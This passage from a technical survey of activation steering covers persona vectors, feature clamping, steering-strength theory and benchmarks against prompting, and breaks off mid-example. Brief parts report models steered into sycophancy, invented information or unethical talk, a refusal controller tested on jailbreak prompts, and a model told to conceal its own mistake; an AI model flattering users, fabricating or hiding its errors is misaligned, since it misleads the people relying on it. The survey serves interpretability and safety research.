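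Later work that reuses the recipe describes its parts. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), each trait comes with opposing system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model how to behave), a set of questions, and instructions for a second model that judges the answers. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applied the recipe to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, gives the steps in more detail:

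1. The model answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
2. A judge model rates from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer shows the trait. A pair stays in the set only if the positive answer scores at least 50 and the negative one less.
3. A program averages the stream over all the tokens of each answer, then averages the differences over all pairs. This produces one vector per layer, of which the study used the one from layer 20 of 28.

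Models often don't follow instructions to behave badly, so without the filter, some of the "evil" examples would be ordinary polite answers and the difference between the averages would shrink.

When Anthropic added the vectors, the models began to talk about unethical acts, flatter the user or invent information, depending on the trait. The same vectors can also be used to predict a trait. The stream's component along the evil vector was larger on prompts that led to evil answers, even before the model had written anything. Showing that a direction both predicts and produces a trait supports the linear representation hypothesis more strongly than either result alone.

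A persona vector is specific to a particular state of a model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these vectors keep changing during pretraining, mostly early on, and that the changes correspond to different versions of the trait, such as more or less sadism within evil. Steering a trait also may not require a vector built for it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made vectors for roles the model can play were almost as effective as a purpose-built sycophancy vector at changing how readily a model agrees.

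### Clamping a feature

All the vectors so far depend on someone thinking of a concept first. A **sparse autoencoder** finds directions without being told what to look for. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite the stream as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The directions dᵢ, called features, are the same for every text, and b is a constant vector. The coefficients fᵢ depend on the token, and most of them are zero. People name a feature after looking at the texts on which its coefficient is high.

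One could steer by adding α · dₖ as before. **Clamping** instead sets the coefficient of feature k to a chosen value c:

h ← h + (c − fₖ) · dₖ

The amount added now depends on how active the feature already is:

| Coefficient before | After adding α = 10 | After clamping to 10 | Amount added by clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 25 | 10 | −5 |

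Clamping to 0 removes the feature wherever it occurs, which no fixed α can do.

The best-known case is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that the feature is active when the model reads about the bridge or sees a picture of it, and that turning it up makes the answers centre on the bridge. A summary of the research, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, says that setting the feature to ten times its highest normal value made the model identify itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic let the public try a version with the feature turned up. The programmer Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (*Golden Gate Claude*, Willison 2024).

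The demonstration uses feature values far outside the normal range. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that Anthropic's own scoring method rates a typical text that activates the feature as irrelevant to the bridge. The feature's name therefore describes what the feature represents at high values, and a moderate clamp might have a different effect. Features also overlap. Anthropic found features for Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square, two other San Francisco landmarks, close to the one for the bridge. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding 100 along one also adds 50 along the other.

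### Why a raw α does not carry over

Take a vector of length 10 that is perpendicular to the residual stream. Its effect on what the next branch reads depends on how long the stream is:

| Stream length | Length added | Relative strength | Change in the stream's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 11.3° |
| 500 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.1° |
| 500 | 100 | 0.20 | 11.3° |

Because of normalization, the added vector affects the next branch only by changing the stream's direction. The weight α therefore has to be ten times as large for a stream vector of length 500 as for one of length 50 to have the same effect.

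A vector's relative strength can also vary across the layers of a single model. At the growth rate that Heimersheim and Turner measured in GPT2-XL, a vector with a relative strength of 0.20 at layer 5 would have one of 0.04 at layer 41. Recording a separate vector at each layer partly compensates for this, because a longer stream usually gives longer difference vectors. Panickssery and colleagues kept the vectors' natural lengths for this reason. They note that their search for the best layer used the same α throughout, so another layer might have performed best with a different α.

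Raw α values are even less comparable between models. Multiplying the embeddings and all branch outputs of a pre-norm model by 10 leaves its predictions unchanged, but the same steering vector then needs ten times the α to have the same effect. In practice, Beam scales its stream down by dividing the running sum of n terms by √n. After 100 terms, the stream is a tenth as long as the plain sum, so a steering vector added there should also be a tenth as long.

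The remedy is to make the addition proportional to the stream. If v̂ is v divided by its own length, then

h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

and α is the relative strength. Xenos and colleagues set the strength in this way at each token. So do Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, who steered reasoning models towards correct solutions that don't run too long. For each model they sampled four solutions to each of 512 mathematics problems. They subtracted the average stream of all the other attempts from that of the attempts that reached the right answer within a token limit.

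Lu and colleagues then chose the layer and α by having the model finish second-group attempts at other problems. In DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the best setting raised the share of correct endings from 26.6 to 66.0 per cent. This somewhat overstates the gain, because they chose the setting on the same problems they used to measure it. They then trained an unsteered copy to imitate the steered model, which raised the copy's average score on four mathematics competitions from 67.6 to 71.9 per cent.

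The relative form corrects only for the stream's length. A relative strength of 0.2 has less effect if v̂ points partly along the stream, and later layers may be more sensitive to one direction than to another. The relative form also adds very large vectors at tokens where the stream is unusually long. In Llama-3.1-8B the stream at the first position reaches 310 times its normal length, so a relative strength of 0.2 would add a vector 62 times as long as an ordinary stream. Lu and colleagues avoid that position by adding the direction only from the last token of the prompt onward.

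### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Another way to get a vector, besides recording differences, is to train its entries and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. The model attempts mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and training shifts the vector so that correct attempts become more likely. The vector starts at zero, and training also sets its length, so nobody has to choose α.

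Their earlier work had found that one such vector in every layer can match the accuracy of full fine-tuning. To see what the vectors do, they trained a vector in one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In most layers, the vector raised the average score on six mathematics tests.

No branch comes after the vector added at the last layer, so it affects the output only by raising or lowering logits. In Qwen, this vector closed more than half of the gap between the original and the fully trained model. It favoured the token "To" most. Its effect was concentrated on the first token of the answer, even though the vector is the same at every position, because adding a constant to a token's logit matters mainly where that token is already plausible.

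Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the start of each answer. This raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of what the vector had achieved. Much of the apparent gain in reasoning therefore came from a better first word. In Llama, the effect was weaker and the favoured word was "Step". When the model always took its most likely token, starting the answer with "Step" worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbs all the later tokens.

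The vector at the next-to-last layer passes through one more attention sublayer and one more MLP, and it raised accuracy further in Qwen. When Sinii and colleagues added it after the attention sublayer instead of before, more than half of the gain remained in Qwen and about 70 per cent in Llama. In Qwen, they recovered the rest by also passing the vector through a single attention head, without changing which tokens that head attended to.

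A short calculation explains how this is possible. A head's fractions aᵢ add up to 1, so if every token's input to the averaging step gains the same vector s, the head's output becomes

Σ aᵢ(xᵢ + s)W = Σ aᵢxᵢW + sW

with W standing for the head's own matrices. The extra term sW is the same whatever the head attends to, which makes it just another fixed vector for the MLP to read. Accordingly, a vector that they trained directly between attention and the MLP did as well as the original in both models. Besides "To", it favoured words that continue the work, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and the symbols that begin comments in program code.

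The change that an early layer's vector caused was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for a later layer, so the early vectors do not simply turn into the later ones. In Qwen, the vectors from all layers but the last produced similar changes at the end of the network, with cosines of at least 0.75 between them. The last layer's own vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with those changes.

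Sinii and colleagues also moved complete sets of vectors between related models of the same size. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94 per cent of the gain it got from its own vectors. In the 7B family, the instruction-tuned version performed worse with vectors from the mathematics version than with no vectors. A direction may therefore not keep its effect when it is moved between models that share an architecture.

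### A controller for the scale and the layers

A fixed vector acts on every prompt, including those that need no steering. Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, let a small network decide how much to add. At the last token of the prompt, this controller reads the stream in the last third of the layers and returns an overall scale s and a weight wₗ between 0 and 1 for each layer l. During the answer, every layer then adds

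h ← h + α · s · wₗ · v

with α fixed at 2. The vector v has length 1 and is meant to make the model refuse. It is the difference between the average unembedding vectors of words typical of refusals and words typical of answers.

The controller learned from examples to return s = 1 for harmful prompts and s = 0 for harmless ones. These are the refusal rates on three collections of harmful prompts, in per cent, without and with the controller:

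| Model | ToxicChat | Jailbreak prompts | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 → 93.0 | 12.2 → 78.9 | 91.5 → 98.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.0 → 91.0 | 12.0 → 78.0 | 91.1 → 98.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 → 95.0 | 14.0 → 81.7 | 10.2 → 98.2 |

The increases are large, but they are evidence for the overall scale, s, rather than for the layer weights, because the training loss contains only s. Hegazy and colleagues argue that the layer weights learn indirectly through the hidden layer they share with s. That hidden layer learns to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the matrix that turns it into layer weights doesn't affect the loss, so it receives no gradient and keeps its random starting values. The weights may well have patterns that differ between harmful and harmless prompts, as the paper reports, but nothing in the training makes them larger at the layers where steering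 works best.

The additions also accumulate, since every layer adds the same direction and the skip path carries it forward. With s = 1 and all weights at 0.5, the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would add a vector of length 32. Because v comes from the unembedding, part of the effect probably comes from directly increasing the logits of words like "sorry".

### Steering as a permanent bias

Turner and colleagues compare steering vectors to "virtual bias terms". If one adds the same vector at every token, the comparison is exact. The last step of an MLP multiplies its neurons' activations a by a matrix W₂ and adds a bias b, a learned vector that doesn't depend on the text. Steering just after the MLP gives

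h + (W₂a + b) + αv = h + W₂a + (b + αv)

A model with the bias b + αv therefore computes exactly what the steered model does. In the two-token example from the first section, the MLP wrote (0, 2) and steering added (3, 0). An MLP with a bias of (3, 0) writes (3, 2) and leaves the same final stream, (7, 3). One can store the new bias in the model's file and distribute a steered model that needs no special code. Llama's MLPs have no bias, so this method requires adding one. In a model like Beam, which normalizes each branch's output before adding it to the stream, the new term has to come after the normalization.

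One can regard steering as adding a component that writes the same vector v on every text, with α as its component weight. Scaling an ordinary component changes its output matrix, whereas steering changes only a bias.

The equivalence fails when the added vector depends on the token or the text, as it does in clamping, the relative form α‖h‖v̂ and the controller. It doesn't quite hold for contrastive activation addition either, because that method leaves the user's prompt unsteered and the tokens of the answer attend to that prompt.

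Anthropic temporarily added a vector in this way during fine-tuning. Some training data makes a model more sycophantic as a side effect. Adding the sycophancy vector to the stream throughout training supplies that shift, so training changes the weights less to produce it, and the added shift disappears when the vector is removed. Anthropic reports that this limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU, while subtracting the vector after training also reduced the traits but could lower the model's general ability.

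## How steering strength changes the output

Once a steering vector is ready, the main choice left is its strength, α. Doubling α rarely doubles the effect, and some of the words that steering makes more likely at first become less likely again when α is large. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain this with a model simple enough to solve exactly, and check the results on real language models.

### The simplified model

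The vocabulary is divided into concepts that share no tokens, such as lower-case and capital letters. Each context (the text so far) also belongs to one concept. A token z has probability a_z after contexts of its own concept and a smaller probability b_z after all others. Every b_z is above zero, so a capital letter can follow lower-case text, but rarely does.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a simplified model that keeps only the transformer's last step, in which a matrix W turns a vector h into logits, Wh. The model has no layers, attention or normalization. Each context has its own h, which training can place anywhere. They also assume perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities equal those in the training data.

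The steering vector v is a difference of means, here between contexts from the target concept and a set of comparison contexts. Because the model is linear, adding αv to h raises each logit by α times the difference between its averages over the two groups. With perfect training, a logit is the token's log-probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, which softmax ignores. Steering therefore has the same effect as adding αM(z) to the logit of z, where

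M(z) = mean of log p(z) over target contexts − mean of log p(z) over comparison contexts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the log-odds of z, although it compares two probabilities. The steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

with the sum running over the vocabulary. Every target token has a positive M, equal to log(a_z/b_z). A token of another concept has a negative M if some of the comparison contexts belong to its concept, and an M of zero if none do.

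### Why most probabilities rise and then fall

Differentiating the formula gives the rate at which a probability changes with α:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄)

Here M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above this average. Increasing the steering strength moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average rises from the lowest M in the vocabulary to the highest. Once the average passes a token's M, that token becomes less likely from then on. Only tokens with the highest M become more likely throughout, and only those with the lowest M become less likely throughout.

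Suppose we steer towards joy and only three tokens can come next: "ecstatic" with M = 2, "happy" with M = 1 and "gloomy" with M = −1.

| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "gloomy" | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | −0.79 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.86 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at 0.52 when α = 1.73, where the average M reaches 1. Beyond that point, "ecstatic" gains probability faster than "gloomy" loses it, so the probability of "happy" falls. Too much steering towards a concept can therefore make a word that belongs to that concept less likely.

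Off-target tokens have an M of zero or less, so as α increases, the average M exceeds theirs before it reaches that of any target token, and their probabilities peak at a lower α. In this example, a rare fourth token with M = 0 would peak at about α = 0.93. Many off-target tokens peak at a negative α, so positive steering only makes them less likely.

### The S-shaped curve of the target concept

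As steering strength increases, the probability of a single target token can fall, but the combined probability of all target tokens always rises. In the example, the combined probability of "ecstatic" and "happy" rises from 0.10 to 0.49, 0.91, 0.99 and almost 1. The curve is steepest in the middle and flat at both ends.

The combined probability P of the concept's tokens follows an S-shaped curve because its log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), rise in a nearly straight line as α increases. At any α, the slope of this line is the average M of the target tokens minus the average M of the rest, each weighted by current probabilities. The first average is positive and the second is zero or less, so the slope is always positive. It also changes little. In the example, it starts at 2.1 and can never exceed 3, and the log-odds are −2.20, −0.04, 2.30 and 4.87 at the first four strengths.

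The effect of a given steering strength α depends on the prompt, because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability near 0.5 far more than one near 0. The same α can therefore have no apparent effect on one prompt but reverse the answer on another.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derive the same curve from Bayes' rule in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior probability, and both effects add to the log-odds. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about five personas, using up to 128 examples in the prompt and a range of steering strengths. The predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 at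 strengths left out of the fit. The additive rule seems to work well for such questions, but the test measured only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so it can't show whether the model still writes coherent text.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured log-odds on longer answers. For each question, they took two reference answers with opposite leanings, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review, and recorded the log of the ratio of their probabilities in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. As steering strength grew, the log-odds typically rose in a straight line, then bent and levelled off. The straight part agrees with both theories, but the levelling off doesn't fit the simplified model, in which the log-odds of the target keep rising as long as α does.

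### The cost of a small α

The third result concerns cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in a text. Near α = 0 the simplified model's cross-entropy rises by

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M across tokens, weighted by their unsteered probabilities and averaged over contexts. To a first approximation, steering changes the log-probability of each token by α(M(z) − M̄). Some tokens gain and others lose, and in a perfectly trained model these changes average out to exactly zero. What remains is of order α². The variance appears because only differences in M matter to softmax.

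Small steering strengths therefore increase the loss only slightly. In the example with three tokens, α = 0.1 raises the probability of the target concept from 0.10 to 0.12 and increases the loss by 0.002 nats. At α = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.24, a gain seven times as large, but the loss increases by 0.07 nats, about 32 times as much.

The square law is accurate only when α is close to zero. The variance in the example is 0.41, so the formula gives an added loss of 0.20 nats at α = 1 and 0.81 at α = 2, while the true values are 0.36 and 1.87. At still larger strengths, the added loss in the simplified model grows in proportion to α without limit.

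### The limit of a very large α

A real transformer behaves differently at large α because of normalization. Suppose one adds αv at some layer of a pre-norm model. The final stream is then

x = h + αv + R(α)

with h the stream at that layer before steering and R(α) the sum of everything that later branches write. R depends on α, because those branches read the steered stream. But each of them normalizes what it reads, so its input has a limited length however large α is. An attention head averages vectors computed from such inputs, and an MLP turns inputs of limited size into outputs of limited size. R(α) therefore stays below some fixed length, while αv keeps growing.

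Because normalization removes overall length, for positive α

Norm(x) = Norm(v + (h + R(α))/α)

and the fraction shrinks to nothing as α increases. The normalized stream tends to Norm(v), or to Norm(−v) if α is large and negative. In matrix form, the logits tend to LN(±v)Wᵀ, where LN is the final normalization and W now stands for the unembedding matrix. The prompt does not appear in this expression. A model under extreme steering assigns the same probabilities to the next token whatever the user has written.

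The two-token example in the first section has the same limit. As steering along (1, 0) gets stronger, the normalized stream approaches (1.41, 0), where token A has a probability of 0.80. Token A's probability approached the same ceiling as the attention weight grew.

This limit gives a simple explanation for why the measurements of Xu and colleagues level off. If the next-token probabilities stop changing, so does the ratio between the probabilities of two reference answers. Xu and colleagues also scaled a LoRA adapter and a fine-tuned change to an MLP's second matrix, and found similarly shaped curves. Their explanation is that strong steering pushes the stream out of the region it occupied in training, so later layers can no longer process it reliably. The two explanations are compatible. Normalization accounts for the plateau but can't be used to predict the strength at which the text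 starts to deteriorate.

Applying the logit lens to the steering vector instead of the stream also gives LN(v)Wᵀ, so one can calculate, without running the model, which tokens extreme steering would produce. These tokens may be unrelated to the concept, particularly if the vector was recorded at an early layer, where the logit lens can mislead.

The proof requires adding a nonzero vector at every position, including the one that predicts the next token. It doesn't cover the method of Turner and colleagues, which steers only the first few tokens of the prompt. Attention carries only a limited effect from those tokens to later positions, so the stream there need not turn towards v, however large α becomes.

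### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models: a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that they trained themselves, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen3 (up to 8B), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The twelve concepts included moods such as joy and depression, traits such as evil and sycophancy, and subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They used Gemma 3 12B to generate 500 texts expressing each concept. In most runs, the comparison texts were 500 outputs that the tested model generated from an empty prompt.

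To test the first prediction, they plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. As α increased, most of these probabilities rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout. The dominant tokens usually suited the concept when the vectors came from middle or late layers ("ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, "murderous" and "terror" for evil, "cardiovascular" for medicine), but often didn't when the vectors came from early layers. The curves' shape fits the theory, but eight tokens chosen for being likely at the highest strength can't show that most of a vocabulary behaves this way.

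To measure how often a concept appeared in the output, the researchers sampled 32 completions of each of twelve prompts, or 384 completions at each steering strength, and had Gemma 3 12B label whether each one expressed the concept. Most of the curves of concept frequency against strength were S-shaped, though the paper's appendix describes the prediction of this shape as only partly verified and "more often true than false". Curves for lying were less clean than those for joy, steering at early layers gave erratic results, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.

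In some of the failures, the most likely token over a range of strengths was a hyphen or a full stop, and the model produced degenerate text that did not express the concept. This cannot happen in the simplified model, where every off-target token has an M of zero or less. But a real steering vector can favour punctuation as well as the concept, for instance if the texts used to compute it contain many short sentences.

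The judge caused another irregularity when Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil. The curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge wrongly counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and adding examples of such cases to its instructions removed most of it. Three instruction-tuned judges from different developers gave similar curves, but a small base model was unreliable as a judge.

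Under its standard instructions, the judge accepts any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that makes no sense. A score near 1 at the high-strength end of the S-curves therefore means that joyful words appear in nearly every completion. Completions that just repeat a joyful word would also score near 1.

To test the third prediction, the researchers measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. In every model, cross-entropy had a minimum close to α = 0, rose on both sides and levelled off at large strengths. The limit for transformers predicts this plateau, whereas in the simplified model cross-entropy keeps growing. With the vector for evil, accuracy on the MMLU exam also fell as strength increased. The next-token and concept curves kept their general shapes when the researchers built the vectors from only ten pairs of texts.

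### When steering lowers the loss

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from their theorem that "steering necessarily degrades global performance". Any change to a perfectly trained model's probabilities, whether from steering or not, would raise its cross-entropy on the training data, because that cross-entropy is already as low as possible. The theorem's contribution is to show how large the increase from steering is.

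The conclusion no longer follows if the text used for scoring differs from what the model expects. Let q(z) be the frequency of token z in that text. The change in loss is then

log Σ p(z)e^(αM(z)) − α Σ q(z)M(z)

and its slope at α = 0 is the average M that the model expects minus the average M in the text. If the text contains more of the concept than the model expects, the slope is negative and a little steering lowers the loss.

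Suppose the text in the three-token example is more cheerful than the model predicts, with "ecstatic" 5 per cent of the time, "happy" 45 per cent and "gloomy" 50 per cent. The average M is −0.79 for the model and 0.05 for the text, so the loss at first falls by 0.84 nats per unit of α. It reaches its minimum at α = 0.97, 0.48 nats below its starting value, and then rises.

Turner and colleagues' wedding vector lowered a model's perplexity on sentences about weddings without raising it on unrelated ones. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors that raised accuracy in mathematics, which the model's training to predict web text had not optimized for. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured something narrower, finding that vectors for concepts such as evil and depression made several models worse at predicting ordinary web text.

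Xu and colleagues also found that quality generally peaks near zero strength and declines on both sides. They measure quality as the total probability of the two reference answers, which should stay high as long as the model writes a sensible review of either kind. However, it also falls when a steered model writes an equally good review in different words, so the measure may overstate the damage.

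### Neutral words become rare

Steering towards joy should ideally leave words that are neither joyful nor sad alone. For a concept whose tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest M, the paper's text says that its probability "converges back to its unsteered value" at large strengths. The paper's own formula contradicts this. It gives the limit of the average change in the probabilities of the concept's tokens as

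−(1/|C′|) Σ p(z)

where C′ is the concept, |C′| the number of its tokens, and the sum runs over those tokens. This is minus their average unsteered probability. If the change cancels the whole starting value, nothing is left. The proof in the appendix confirms it, since one of its steps is that the concept's total probability goes to zero. The slides for a talk on the paper also describe the curve as a bump.

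The following example has one target token with M = 1, one neutral token with M = 0 and one opposite token with M = −1:

| α | Target | Neutral | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As the steering strength α increases, the neutral token's probability first rises because the opposite token becomes less likely, then falls because the target token becomes more likely. It returns to 0.30 at α = 1.79, while it is falling.

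Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier predicted that steering leaves unrelated concepts unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from different assumptions and definitions, and the formula for p_α(z) suggests how both can be right. The probabilities of two neutral tokens with the same M keep the same ratio at every strength, so steering towards joy makes both "table" and "chair" less likely but need not affect the choice between them.

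Steering a transformer strongly toward joy can make neutral words such as "the" and "of" so unlikely that the model produces only lists of joyful words. Their probability doesn't fall to zero, because the logits tend to finite values as steering strength increases.

### Choosing α

Taimeskhanov and colleagues draw a two-step rule for choosing the steering strength from their results. The first step is to find α*, the largest strength at which the output has not clearly degenerated. Signs of degeneration are that a few tokens take nearly all the probability, or that the output no longer depends on the prompt. The second step is to search between 0 and α* for the strength at which the concept appears most often, while keeping a measure of quality within a fixed limit, such as a rise in cross-entropy of at most 0.05 nats.

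The square law can give a starting point for the second search. In the first three-token example, a trial at α = 0.1 changes the output by 0.0022 nats. If the change grew exactly as α², it would reach a limit of 0.05 nats at α = 0.48. The actual change there is 0.062 nats, so α would have to be slightly lower.

As Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge, the rule narrows the search for a strength but doesn't replace it. They don't compare the rule with trying a range of strengths. The result also depends on the text used to measure quality. Under a budget based on cross-entropy, the wedding vector would have looked like an improvement on wedding sentences, and the vectors for evil and depression would have looked harmful at almost any strength on general web text.

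## Side effects, comparisons with other methods and use by developers

Someone who wants more cheerful text can also ask the model for it or fine-tune the model on cheerful examples. Steering is worth using only if it controls the output better than these alternatives or does less damage.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the three approaches on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each method could learn a concept from 144 examples, half of which expressed it. The model then answered everyday requests, and a judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), for addressing the request (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

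3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 1.5, while an excellent answer that lacks the concept gets 0.

Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that change the residual stream, only ReFT-r1 came close. Wu and colleagues designed it to learn a direction that both detects the concept and makes the desired answers more likely. Directions from sparse autoencoders scored below both ReFT-r1 and plain differences of means. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute that last result in *Steering LLMs?*, reporting that sparse autoencoders come close to fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter when their features are selected and labelled with supervision. This requires labelled examples, however, and part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that they needed none.

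Xenos and colleagues later compared prompting with seven steering methods on AxBench and three other tests. The table shows Gemma-2-9B's scores under four of the conditions. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Method | AxBench concepts | Personality | Emotion | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 79.5 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 71.9 |
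| Contrastive activation addition | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 84.8 |
| Their own method | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 92.2 |

Prompting also did best on AxBench in the other two models. Its poor results elsewhere are less convincing, because the prompt was a single short instruction, while Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering methods separately for each concept. On truthfulness, the model did worse with the instruction than without it, so a better instruction might have closed much of the gap.

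How steering compares with prompting also depends on how specific the concept is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested behaviours at three levels of detail. Prompting did about equally well at all three, while steering matched or beat it at the coarsest level but fell further behind as the descriptions became more specific. AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which can be as narrow as code with syntax errors. Personality traits and emotions are much broader, and this difference fits the pattern in the table.

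Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, suggest another reason why prompting outperforms steering. A prompt changes the stream strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. Their method learns to imitate the effect of a prompt by computing a separate steering strength for each token from the activations. They report that it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench.

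Results were less favourable in a broader test, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 23 methods, including two versions of Heyman and Vandeputte's, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. AxBench checks for side effects only on fluency and relevance. Yang and colleagues also tested knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. No steering method in either model expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. In the larger model, one version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 after normalization.

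The prompts were stronger here, since another language model wrote one for each concept. The conclusion depends on how one adds up the side effects. Yang and colleagues also steered both models at layer 20 in the single-layer methods. That layer is near the middle of the 42-layer model but three quarters of the way up the 26-layer one, where steering usually works less well. Still, the result was the same in both models. Steering has the advantage that its strength can be adjusted continuously, and at high settings it can express a concept more strongly than the prompt does.

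These benchmarks cover steering vectors. Component weights have had no comparable test on general traits, only smaller attempts such as Sadasivan's, in which damping attention heads failed all five times.

### Variation between inputs

A steering vector that works well on average can still have no effect on some inputs, or the opposite of the intended effect. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on dozens of behaviours in Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 chat models. They found that the effect varied widely between inputs, and for some behaviours it went the wrong way on a large share of inputs. Irrelevant details, such as whether the answer that matched the behaviour was "A" or "B", accounted for part of the variation. Most vectors kept working when the prompts changed, but some failed after reasonable rewording.

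The S-shaped curve explains differences in the size of the effect but not effects in the wrong direction, because in the simplified model, steering always makes the target concept more likely.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examined the activation differences that are averaged to make a steering vector, one from each pair of examples. When these differences pointed in similar directions, steering worked better and the average stabilized after fewer pairs.

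A simple calculation shows what more data can and can't repair. Suppose every difference has length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is c. The average of n differences then has a cosine of about √(nc/(1 + (n − 1)c)) with the average of an unlimited number:

| c | 1 pair | 10 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

With 100 pairs, the vector is fairly stable even at c = 0.05. But its cosine with a typical single pair is only 0.22, so it poorly describes what separates the two behaviours on any one input. Collecting more pairs improves the estimate of the average but doesn't make the inputs more alike.

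Side effects vary with the input too. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English examples and used them to steer answers to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. The answers often expressed the intended concept as well as English answers did, but they became less fluent and less relevant. A steering strength that looks safe on English prompts may therefore be too high for other languages.

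### Steering only the tokens that need it

Under the square law, very small steering strengths do little damage, but useful strengths are often larger, and the text then loses coherence. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Qwen3.6-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They used a system prompt to tell the model to conceal its own mistake or treat a distressed user dismissively, and tested whether steering could restore honesty or compassion.

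Adding the same vector at every token worked, but the text deteriorated at high strengths in both models. In Llama, compassionate answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Over a ten-turn conversation, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4 to 18 per cent.

Their remedy is to leave alone any token that already looks right. A classifier trained on good and bad answers supplies a direction v̂ of length 1 and a boundary m. At each token, a program computes ρ, the component of the stream along v̂. If ρ is at or above m, nothing happens. If ρ is below m, one of two rules applies:

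- **Target:** h ← h + (s − ρ) · v̂, which moves the component to a fixed value s. This is clamping with a threshold.
- **Mirror:** h ← h + 2α(m − ρ) · v̂, which at α = 1 reflects the component across the boundary.

For example, let bad answers have an average component of −4 and good ones 4, with the boundary at 0. Uniform steering at α = 1 adds the gap of 8 everywhere, and the target is 4:

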